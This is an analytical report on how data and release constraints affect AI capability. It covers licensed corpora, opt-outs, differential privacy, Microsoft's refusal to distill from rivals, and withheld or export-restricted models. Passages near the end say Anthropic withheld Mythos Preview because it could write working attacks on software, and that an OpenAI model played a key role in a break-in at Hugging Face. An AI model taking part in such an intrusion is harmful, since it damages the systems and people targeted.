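Better collection of openly licensed text more than halved the gap to FineWeb, from 6.4 points to 2.9. (The printed averages don't match the seven scores reported for each model, which average 39.2 for the Common Pile and 42.4 for FineWeb, a gap of 3.2.) Nearly three-quarters of the remaining gap comes from HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Openly licensed text contains few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies or sports, which matter a great deal for HellaSwag. The Common Pile model scored slightly higher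 than the FineWeb model on MMLU.

The 2.9 points could overstate the capability lost, because none of the tests covered programming and the Common Pile contains a good deal of code. They could also understate it, because a developer that dropped the licence rule could train on FineWeb and the Common Pile together, and this mixture might beat either one alone.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. They compared them with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text.

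| Model | Training tokens | Average of all 11 tests | Average without the two programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

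Comma beat both Llama models overall but trailed them by 1 to 1.5 points when programming is left out. A licence rule does little harm to programming ability because programmers have published so much code under open licences. The models Comma was compared with also date from 2023 and early 2024, and the Comma team could use training methods developed since then, so Comma could match them even if the licence rule reduced its capability.

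Qwen3's lead doesn't measure the capability cost either, because Qwen3 was trained with about twenty times as much compute as Comma v0.1-2T. It's unclear whether a developer could train for that long on licensed text. After filtering, the Common Pile is 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens at the ratio Kandpal and colleagues report. More than a third of it is patents, which they used sparingly. To train the 2-trillion-token model, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and they warn that this much repetition probably brings diminishing returns. A run of 30 trillion tokens, like the main one for MAI-Thinking-1, would go through the whole collection about 65 times. A frontier developer could therefore lose far more than 3 points by following a strict licence rule, even though a small model loses very little.

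The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. An opt-out filter would remove some of this text, however. For example, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, blocks AI crawlers, but its users' posts carry an open licence, and the Common Pile includes them from a public archive. A developer that wants to follow both licences and opt-outs has to decide which counts when they conflict.

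### Opt-outs at a larger scale

Apertus, a family of Swiss models, is the largest public test of an opt-out rule. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to web pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger model took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, as much as the main run of MAI-Thinking-1.

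The next table compares the models before post-training. OLMo 2 is a fully open family whose developers focused on English, while Llama and Qwen come from companies that publish their models but not their training data.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU | INCLUDE (exam questions in 44 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 | 48.8 |
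| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 60.5 | 33.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 69.7 |

The small Apertus model is about as good as Llama's, and better in other languages. The large one scores 10.7 points below Llama on MMLU. One could read this as a loss that grows with scale, because a larger model can absorb more facts, so it loses more when they are missing.

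The details fit a problem in training the large model better than they fit a lack of text. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the Apertus score on MMLU by only 3.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Llama. The larger Apertus model scored lower than the smaller one on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on questions about Switzerland. Missing text can limit how much a larger model improves, but it shouldn't make the larger model worse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule didn't give them time to work out how the learning rate should change with model size. After post-training, the large model led the small one on MMLU by 8.7 points, so it may have learned more than the first tests showed.

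The models also differed in many ways besides opt-outs. About 40% of the training data was in languages other than English, which probably helped on INCLUDE and hurt on MMLU. The team removed the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages, and used only permissively licensed code. It also excluded about 2% of tokens from the training objective so that the model wouldn't memorise passages word for word. Without a second 70-billion-parameter model trained on the blocked pages, nobody can say how much of the 10.7 points is due to robots.txt.

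### Books and newspapers

Norway's government wanted to know what Norwegian authors' work was worth to AI developers before designing a scheme to pay the authors. At its request, the National Library and two universities trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without books and newspapers that publishers control, after rights holders agreed to the research. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Commercial developers rarely publish such experiments.

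The model trained with this material scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks. That is a relative gain, so a score of 50 would become 53.4. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but their data differed in more than the books and newspapers. The larger collection had 42 billion more words, 26 billion of them from publishers. Most of the rest was presumably foreign-language text, which the team increased to keep the balance between languages.

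To separate the effects of different kinds of text, de la Rosa and colleagues took the model trained without publishers' material and continued training it on one subset at a time.

| Added text | Change in average performance |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

These models had about 16% more training than the one they started from, which may explain part of the gains. Training on fiction lowered the average score despite the extra training, though it made the model's writing more varied. The tests include little that knowledge of novels would help with, such as creative writing or understanding a plot, so the average may greatly understate fiction's value to a company that sells a writing assistant.

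Training on newspapers helped in Norway but made no difference in the English experiment by Fan and colleagues, probably because good Norwegian text is scarce. When an English newspaper opts out, thousands of other pages report the same events, but a Norwegian developer has far fewer substitutes.

The benefit nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A model that has already seen a great deal of text may gain little from more, which would make copyrighted text less important to large developers. But if Mistral's undisclosed training data already contained similar material, the experiment only shows that adding more of it doesn't help.

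### The cost of private training

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee about single passages. Let D and D′ be two training collections that differ in one passage, M the training procedure, which is partly random, and S any set of models it might produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 2, including a passage makes any outcome at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. An attacker who studies the finished model therefore learns little about whether a particular passage was in the data.

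To train a model privately, the developer calculates how each passage would change the model's parameters, limits the size of that change, sums the changes, and adds random noise to the total. The noise matters less when it is spread over more passages, so private training needs very large batches.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, at the time the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee was ε = 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 passages each, which comes to 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data. The run took nearly four times as much compute as training Comma v0.1-2T, which has seven times as many parameters.

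Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) later tested its factual accuracy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and used another model to check each claim against the original. The table combines their results with Google's.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
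|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims, articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Sinha and colleagues put the loss at roughly five years of progress, by far the largest delay for any limit in this section. In return, they detected no memorised training text in VaultGemma, while every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some. The comparison is confounded because VaultGemma used the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2. But Ramesh and colleagues found a similar accuracy gap between VaultGemma and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data.

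The training procedure reduces factual knowledge most because it limits what the model can learn from a few passages, and rare facts, like secrets, appear in only a few. VaultGemma scored 72% below Gemma 3 on TriviaQA and 27% below it on ARC-Easy.

Developers can lose less capability by training a model normally on public text and using differential privacy only for a sensitive collection, such as a hospital's records. Ramesh and colleagues simulated this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data in place of the sensitive collection. Ordinary training on the new articles raised the share of correct claims about AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private training with ε = 16, a fairly weak guarantee, raised it only to 33.8%, losing about four-fifths of the benefit. With the stronger guarantee of ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, slightly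 lower than before training on the articles. GPT-J largely retained what it had learned before the private training.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on made-up facts. At ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts it saw 900 times. That threshold wouldn't apply to a run with VaultGemma's huge batches, since VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2.

Privately trained versions of GPT-J often had lower perplexity than the ordinary version but stated fewer correct facts. A developer that used only the model's loss to express the effect of private training as an equivalent change in compute could therefore conclude that private training did not reduce capability.

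### Whether the results hold at the frontier

Almost all the clean experiments used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained on a small part of the available text. Each run in the opt-out table used 100 billion tokens, while the compliant collection in the second setting held 4.5 trillion. At that scale, removing 8% of the text changes the mixture but doesn't cause a shortage. Larger models also memorise more, and Fan and colleagues note that their models were too small to test scientific reasoning reliably.

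For a frontier developer that already uses all the good text it can find, the same filter slightly reduces the supply. To train on as many tokens as before, the developer would go through the remaining text 1.09 times instead of once. Earlier research that the Norwegian team relied on found that two or three passes do little harm. Even if half of all text disappeared, the developer would need only two passes.

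The greater risk is that opt-outs concentrate in subjects where the blocked text is hard to replace. Blocked sites are disproportionately about news, science and health, and the losses researchers have found are in medicine and structured knowledge. If the owners of 80% of the good text on some medical specialty opted out, the developer would have to train on the remaining 20% five times to keep the specialty's share of training, and facts that appeared only in the blocked text would still be missing.

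Opt-outs have also become more common. Few of the most affected sites blocked AI crawlers before mid-2023. By April 2024, opt-outs covered 5–7% of the tokens in three large web collections, and by January 2025 they covered 8% of FineWeb-Edu. The collections differ, so the figures don't give a reliable growth rate. Still, a gap near zero in January 2025 is a weak basis for predicting how much capability developers would lose by following the same rule two years later.

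### Losing text or paying for it

A developer can often avoid losing capability by buying a licence, in which case the constraint costs money instead. In the earlier example of a $50 million run, making up for the missing text with extra compute cost $11 million, so a licence would be cheaper at any fee below that. A licence would be worth more if it covered several models, or text that no amount of compute can replace.

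By this reasoning, a general-purpose developer would pay very little for the average English news site, since removing more than a thousand of them made no measurable difference. A company that sells to hospitals would pay more for medical publishers' text. Both amounts could be far below what the text cost to write. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying even low wages to the people who wrote a model's training data would cost billions of dollars. That estimate values their labour and doesn't measure how much capability the text would add.

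Measuring the benefit of copyrighted text can also change what rights holders allow. When the Norwegian team shared its results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of agreements that had allowed their newspapers to be redistributed for language technology. The team therefore couldn't release the models it had trained, including those trained without the publishers' protected books and newspapers. It removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained replacements, which performed as well as the originals.

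## What developers lose by not training on other models' outputs

AI companies often forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs they buy, and some developers would refuse to do so even if it were allowed. Refusing means giving up distillation, which is probably the cheapest way to acquire an ability that another company's model already has. Microsoft's refusal to use distillation for MAI-Thinking-1 is well documented, but the company has not measured how much capability the model lost as a result.

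### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". A developer with full access to the teacher can copy the probability it gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability q(v) and the student gives it p(v), training reduces

−Σ q(v)·log p(v)

A teacher model might give "big" a probability of 70% and "large" 25%. The student model learns both figures, whereas ordinary text shows only the word its author chose. Companies that sell access to a model usually return just the text, so an outsider collects many answers and trains a model on them as if people had written them.

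Training on another model's outputs takes little money or compute. A million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost a developer $100,000 at $10 per million tokens. Training a model of MAI-Thinking-1's size on them once would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one three-thousandth of the compute used in MAI-Thinking-1's main pre-training run.

Learning a skill without a teacher model takes far more work. In Microsoft AI's description of its reinforcement learning, the model first attempts each problem 16 times. Microsoft drops the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the attempts succeed, and otherwise collects 128 answers. It then trains only on problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%. A problem that the model solves one time in a hundred will almost never qualify, because the model would need 13 correct answers out of 128 and would average about one. A teacher's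 solution to that problem could help immediately. It also gives the student a target at every token, while reinforcement learning gives a whole answer a single score. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips, and 4,096 of them only generated answers.

Louis-François Bouchard, co-founder of the training company Towards AI, says a developer with a strong model can quickly generate a million more examples, while finding and checking real human data is slow and expensive.

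### What "no distillation" still allows

Microsoft's rule forbids only the first practice in this table.

| Practice | Example from MAI-Thinking-1 | Does it copy another company's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from an outside model | None, according to Microsoft | Yes |
| Self-distillation | Training a fresh copy on about a million solutions by earlier versions | No |
| Synthetic data | 130,000 practice tasks in simulated businesses, such as travel booking | Only if an outside model writes them |
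| Filtering with an outside model | Alibaba's Qwen3-30B rating web pages about code | It copies no wording, but the outside model's judgement affects what stays |

Self-distillation is central to Microsoft's method. The company saves solutions that its model finds during reinforcement learning, then takes a copy that hasn't been through reinforcement learning and trains it to reproduce them. Training continues from that copy. This let Microsoft recover when a training run collapsed and transfer reasoning skills to a newer base model without starting again. Microsoft also used self-distillation to combine its three specialist models into one.

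Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says the company did not use publicly available general-purpose models to create synthetic outputs "for direct training". Versions of its own model wrote them instead. The word "direct" matters because outside models did help select the data. A small Qwen model converted every web page into a list of numbers, which Microsoft's own quality filter used to discard the bottom 70% of general English pages.

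Some AI-written text probably also got into the training data by accident. Microsoft AI used a detector and manual checks to exclude websites full of it. But more than half of the pre-training tokens were code, mostly from public GitHub repositories. This code was collected up to June 2025, when many programmers already used AI assistants. The code filters Microsoft AI describes remove machine-made files such as build outputs, but they would not catch a function a programmer had copied from a chatbot.

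The capability cost of the rule is therefore the benefit of deliberately copying a rival, beyond whatever the model picked up from public text.

### The training data behind the slogan

At launch, Microsoft AI called its data "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade". It started from a crawl of about 1.2 trillion web pages. Filtering out policy violations, adult content and blocked sites left 794 billion pages, removing exact copies left 423 billion, and removing near-copies left 190 billion, about 73 billion of them in English. Microsoft also added 24 billion pages from Common Crawl.

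| Type of text | Unique tokens available | Tokens used in the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| General web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| Other text in languages besides English | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |

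Books and journals, which Microsoft acquired from publishers and other providers, supplied only 3% of the tokens. Microsoft confirms that the data includes copyrighted material. It keeps its full list of datasets and suppliers secret, so perhaps only Microsoft, and not its customers, can trace the data.

The table also suggests that a teacher model might have helped most with mathematics. Microsoft had more general web text than it wanted but only 300 billion tokens of good mathematics, which it repeated more than five times on average. A developer willing to use a rival's model could have generated new problems and solutions with it instead. Microsoft has not tested whether training on those would have worked better than repeating the same text again.

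After the main run, Microsoft trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with much longer documents and a higher share of mathematics and science. The text came from the same collection, so Microsoft refused to use synthetic text here too.

### How MAI-Thinking-1 compares

The scores in this table come from Microsoft AI, which took the other companies' figures from their own documents.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
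|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | — | — |
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 84.9 | — | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 87.7 | — | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 |

The launch announcement described MAI-Thinking-1 as "toe-to-toe" with the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus led by only 0.6 points. But Opus led by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

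The base models, before reinforcement learning, rank differently. Microsoft measured how well several of them predicted private texts using bits per byte, a form of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer and is lower when predictions are better.

| Base model | Code | Questions and answers | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.248 | 0.446 | 0.404 | 0.385 |
| MAI-Base-1 (behind MAI-Thinking-1) | 0.244 | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.384 |
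| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.240 | 0.434 | 0.394 | 0.379 |

Microsoft's base model beat Kimi K2 on all four sets, but MAI-Thinking-1 trailed Kimi K2.6 on every test where both have a score. Keeping AI-written text out of pre-training does not seem to have left Microsoft with a weak base model. MAI-Thinking-1's deficit more likely arose after pre-training, in the stage where developers usually apply distillation.

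That stage also differed in other ways. MAI-Thinking-1 was Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model, and the company had not built practice environments for command-line work. Kimi K2.6 was released after K2 and may have had more pre-training. The base-model comparison therefore narrows down where the gap arose but doesn't show how much of it distillation would have closed.

Microsoft could measure the loss fairly simply by taking two copies of MAI-Base-1, training one on a rival model's solutions, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. Comparing them at the start of reinforcement learning would show the immediate benefit of copying, and comparing them after thousands of steps would show whether it lasted. Microsoft AI published detailed ablations of its architecture and data, but none of this kind.

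### The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6

Microsoft advertised that people preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in a blind test. Professional raters compared the two models' answers to 1,276 English-language requests. MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of the comparisons, lost 45% and tied the rest.

If each request counts once, a four-point lead has a margin of error of about five points. Preference strength is slightly better evidence. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, raters favoured Microsoft's model by an average of 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.06. The advantage came from style and conciseness, and the two models were about equal on factual accuracy, completeness and following instructions. The test also left out requests that needed a coding environment or other tools, where Sonnet is ahead on the benchmarks.

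MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet on AIME 2025 depends on the token limit. It scored 97.0% with a limit of 256,000 tokens per answer, but 95.0% with 128,000, slightly below the 95.6% that Anthropic reported for Sonnet.

Microsoft AI ran a more consistent comparison by testing both models itself on 14 other benchmarks. MAI-Thinking-1 scored higher on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions (69 against 50), but lower on specialist medical questions (43 against 49) and on using software tools (72 against 76). Most of the other results were close.

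These results show that a developer can refuse to distill from rivals and still build an assistant about as good as a popular commercial one. Even a perfect tie couldn't show how much capability the developer gave up by refusing, because nothing suggests that Sonnet 4.6 learned from other companies' models, so the two developers may both have followed the same rule. If Anthropic trained Sonnet partly on answers from its own larger models, that would be closer to Microsoft's self-distillation.

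### What experiments say about the benefit

The clearest measurement comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One version learned through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other imitated about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
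|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation gave a mid-sized model 26 more points on a hard mathematics test than reinforcement learning did, with much less computing. The comparison leaves out the computing used to train R1, but a company that copies a rival's model avoids that too. Reinforcement learning has improved a great deal since then, so a better method might have closed part of the gap.

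Even a small number of examples can have a large effect. The s1.1-32B model in the *Safety Tax* experiment gained more than 20 points on reasoning tests after training on only 1,000 problems with solutions by R1.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained open models on ChatGPT's answers for an earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters thought the models were competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had mostly copied its confident style and had hardly improved at tasks that the examples did not cover. DeepSeek's result may have been better because R1's long solutions show the steps behind a conclusion, including false starts and corrections, which short chatbot answers leave out.

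Benchmarks can also exaggerate the benefit of training on another model's outputs. Microsoft AI found that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60% on MRCR, which tests counting and copying in very long texts, while the best models reached 95%. A much smaller Microsoft model then passed 90% after training on 1,000 artificial examples of the same task. Microsoft had no evidence that this made the model better at anything else, and stopped prioritizing the benchmark. A model trained on a rival's answers could close a 30-point gap in the same way, without becoming much more useful, if those answers resemble the benchmark.

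### Whether copied abilities hold a model back later

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has built its strategy on the idea that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". Microsoft AI also argues that a model trained to imitate another struggles to adapt to new situations. Its claim that imitated abilities are less robust, and so a poor base for long reinforcement learning, is the easiest to test.

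Microsoft's experience with self-distillation supports only part of this argument. Each time Microsoft restarted training from imitated solutions, the model kept improving, so imitation does not prevent further learning. About a million solutions were enough to match the teacher, but using far more risked narrowing the range of answers the model would try, giving it less variety to learn from during reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning resumed, solutions taken only from the teacher's final version also gave worse results than a mixture from several strong versions, perhaps because they were less varied.

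Training on a rival's outputs could cause more problems than training on those of the developer's own earlier model, because the rival's text is less like what the student would write. Xie and colleagues' work on safety training is consistent with this, since examples did less damage when restated in the model's own words. A developer might reduce the problem by restating the rival's outputs in the same way, or by collecting solutions from several teachers. It can also distill first and then use reinforcement learning.

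The ordinary commercial case for distillation is therefore strong for a company that is behind, which can acquire known skills for less money and spend the savings on developing new ones. The benefit shrinks as the company catches up, because a teacher model has fewer skills to pass on to a student of similar ability. A developer with the best model loses almost nothing by refusing to copy weaker ones. Even if Microsoft's argument about robustness is wrong, the capability it gives up by following its rule should shrink as its models improve.

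### Microsoft's later models

On 15 October 2026, Microsoft announced a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2, and Microsoft AI (2026) published *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion for each token. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by Business Insider.

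Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-2 for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. If Microsoft used the chips about as efficiently as it had for MAI-Base-1, the run took roughly 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, four times as many as MAI-Base-1's main run.

Outsiders can't check Suleyman's comparison, which relied on private tests and confidential information about OpenAI's models. The tests measured how well the models predict patterns in data, so they missed most of what post-training adds. If Microsoft kept to its rule against synthetic text, the result is further evidence that a developer can build a strong base model without such text. It is much weaker evidence about whether training on a rival's solutions would help turn that base model into a better reasoning model.

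Greater efficiency can also hide what a developer loses by following a constraint. Suppose Microsoft needed a quarter of OpenAI's compute, even though refusing outside data had doubled its requirement. It would still look efficient, but without the rule it might have needed only an eighth of OpenAI's compute.

At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft presented Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). A strong score from any of the seven models would be encouraging for Microsoft's approach, but it would not separate the effect of the rule against training on other models' outputs from the effects of five more months of work and better hardware.

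### Did distillation narrow the gap between China and the United States?

Comparisons with Chinese models might be more informative than the one with Sonnet, because US officials say some Chinese developers train on other models' outputs, which Microsoft refuses to do. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation from American models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

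Part of the dispute is over how much distillation helped Chinese developers. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the answer, and neither included a measurement.

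Evidence that a company collected millions of answers from another developer's model would show that it tried to distill that model, but not how much its own models improved as a result. The gain depends on how many of the answers it used, what its models learned from them, and what the company would have done instead. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 shows that distillation can greatly improve a mid-sized model when the teacher is much stronger. But R1 is DeepSeek's own model, so a company with a good reasoning model can get much of the benefit without using another developer's outputs.

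Microsoft's tests of base models are also evidence against distillation being the main explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted all four sets of private text better than any other model tested, and vendors had written three of those sets for Microsoft. Copying chatbot answers late in training wouldn't produce that result. AI-written text in pre-training might have contributed, but so did the model's size, as it uses 40% more parameters per token than MAI-Base-1. DeepSeek is evidently also quite skilled at pre-training.

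The accusation is more plausible for finished models. Kimi K2.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1 even though the Kimi K2 base model had the weaker results, and training on solutions from American models could be part of the reason. More practice environments and more experience with reasoning models could also explain the result.

Cutting off access could provide better evidence. If American companies blocked the accused developers on a known date, and those developers' finished models then improved more slowly while their base models kept pace, the loss of distillation would be the most likely cause. The test would work only if the developers' chip supply stayed the same.

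## Models that are withheld, delayed or legally restricted

Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test. Developers also have models that they use internally or share with a few partners, and these can be their strongest. A company that releases late therefore looks weaker than it is, even if it has given up no capability.

### From finished training to general release

A new model usually goes to the developer's own staff, then to selected customers, and finally to everyone. Staff often start working with an early version while the developer is still training it.

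Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's internal systems, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). By 26 March some customers were testing it, Nolan (2026) reported after a data leak revealed the model's existence. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave access only to partners that maintain important software. The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out. That was 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after internal use began.

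A little algebra shows what such a wait does to a comparison. Suppose developers A and B improve at the same steady rate of g points a year. A releases each model d_A months after finishing it, and B does so after d_B months. At any date, the public sees A's work from d_A months ago and B's from d_B months ago, so B appears to lead by

gap = g · (d_A − d_B) / 12

If developers A and B have equally capable models in private but wait d_A and d_B months to release them, A appears d_A − d_B months behind B in public. For example, if A waits four months and B waits one, A appears three months behind, or about 4.2 points on Epoch AI's index at the frontier's rate of 16.6 points a year. If both wait four months, the public gap is zero, and comparing the two developers can't reveal the delay.

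Capability rises in jumps with each new model, so such a gap opens and closes suddenly. A ranking made the day before a release can look very different from one made the day after. At the average slope, 105 days correspond to 4.8 index points, but this probably understates the capability Anthropic was withholding in the spring, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend.

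### Models that Anthropic and OpenAI kept back

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them, and the company wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold the model.

Wider access depended on whether Anthropic could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before Fable 5's launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. An Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) that the company knew its filters would block some harmless requests at first, but wanted to make the model available as soon as it could. Developers can release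 a model earlier by using cruder filters, but this makes the model less useful, and an estimate based only on release dates would miss that loss.

The delay has not ended for hacking capabilities. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 did about as well on cybersecurity tests as its fallback, Opus 4.8. The company kept the same split in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It did so again with version 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for the public version and 75.3% for the restricted one on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. For cybersecurity and protein design, the same page gives scores only for Mythos 5.2, so a reader who took them as scores for the public version would overrate it.

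In August, Anthropic disclosed a model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and found it noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks.

The size of the hidden lead is unclear. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. But Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, more than its successor, so the test may reflect something narrower than general ability. thezvi guesses that the index understates the lead, because Anthropic had little reason to give an internal model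 a full set of general skills. Anthropic is also less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 should not be counted as a delayed product. Anthropic may instead be withholding it because it is too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Whatever the reason, Anthropic can still use Model 2 to write code and data for the next Claude. When a model's release is limited, its developer loses revenue and whatever it would have learned from customers, but its research may hardly slow.

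Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic publishes risk reports. They learned of an unnamed OpenAI model because it played a key role in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated the model. If a developer publishes less and has had no such incident, its unreleased models could be further ahead of its public ones than outsiders realise.

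### The government limits of June 2026

The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

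Formally, the directive was a licence requirement. The Commerce Department imposed it through an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

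Both grounds are open to challenge. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department concluded that remote use of software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Fable users send prompts and get answers without seeing the model's parameters. The department might reply that a foreign company could extract the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

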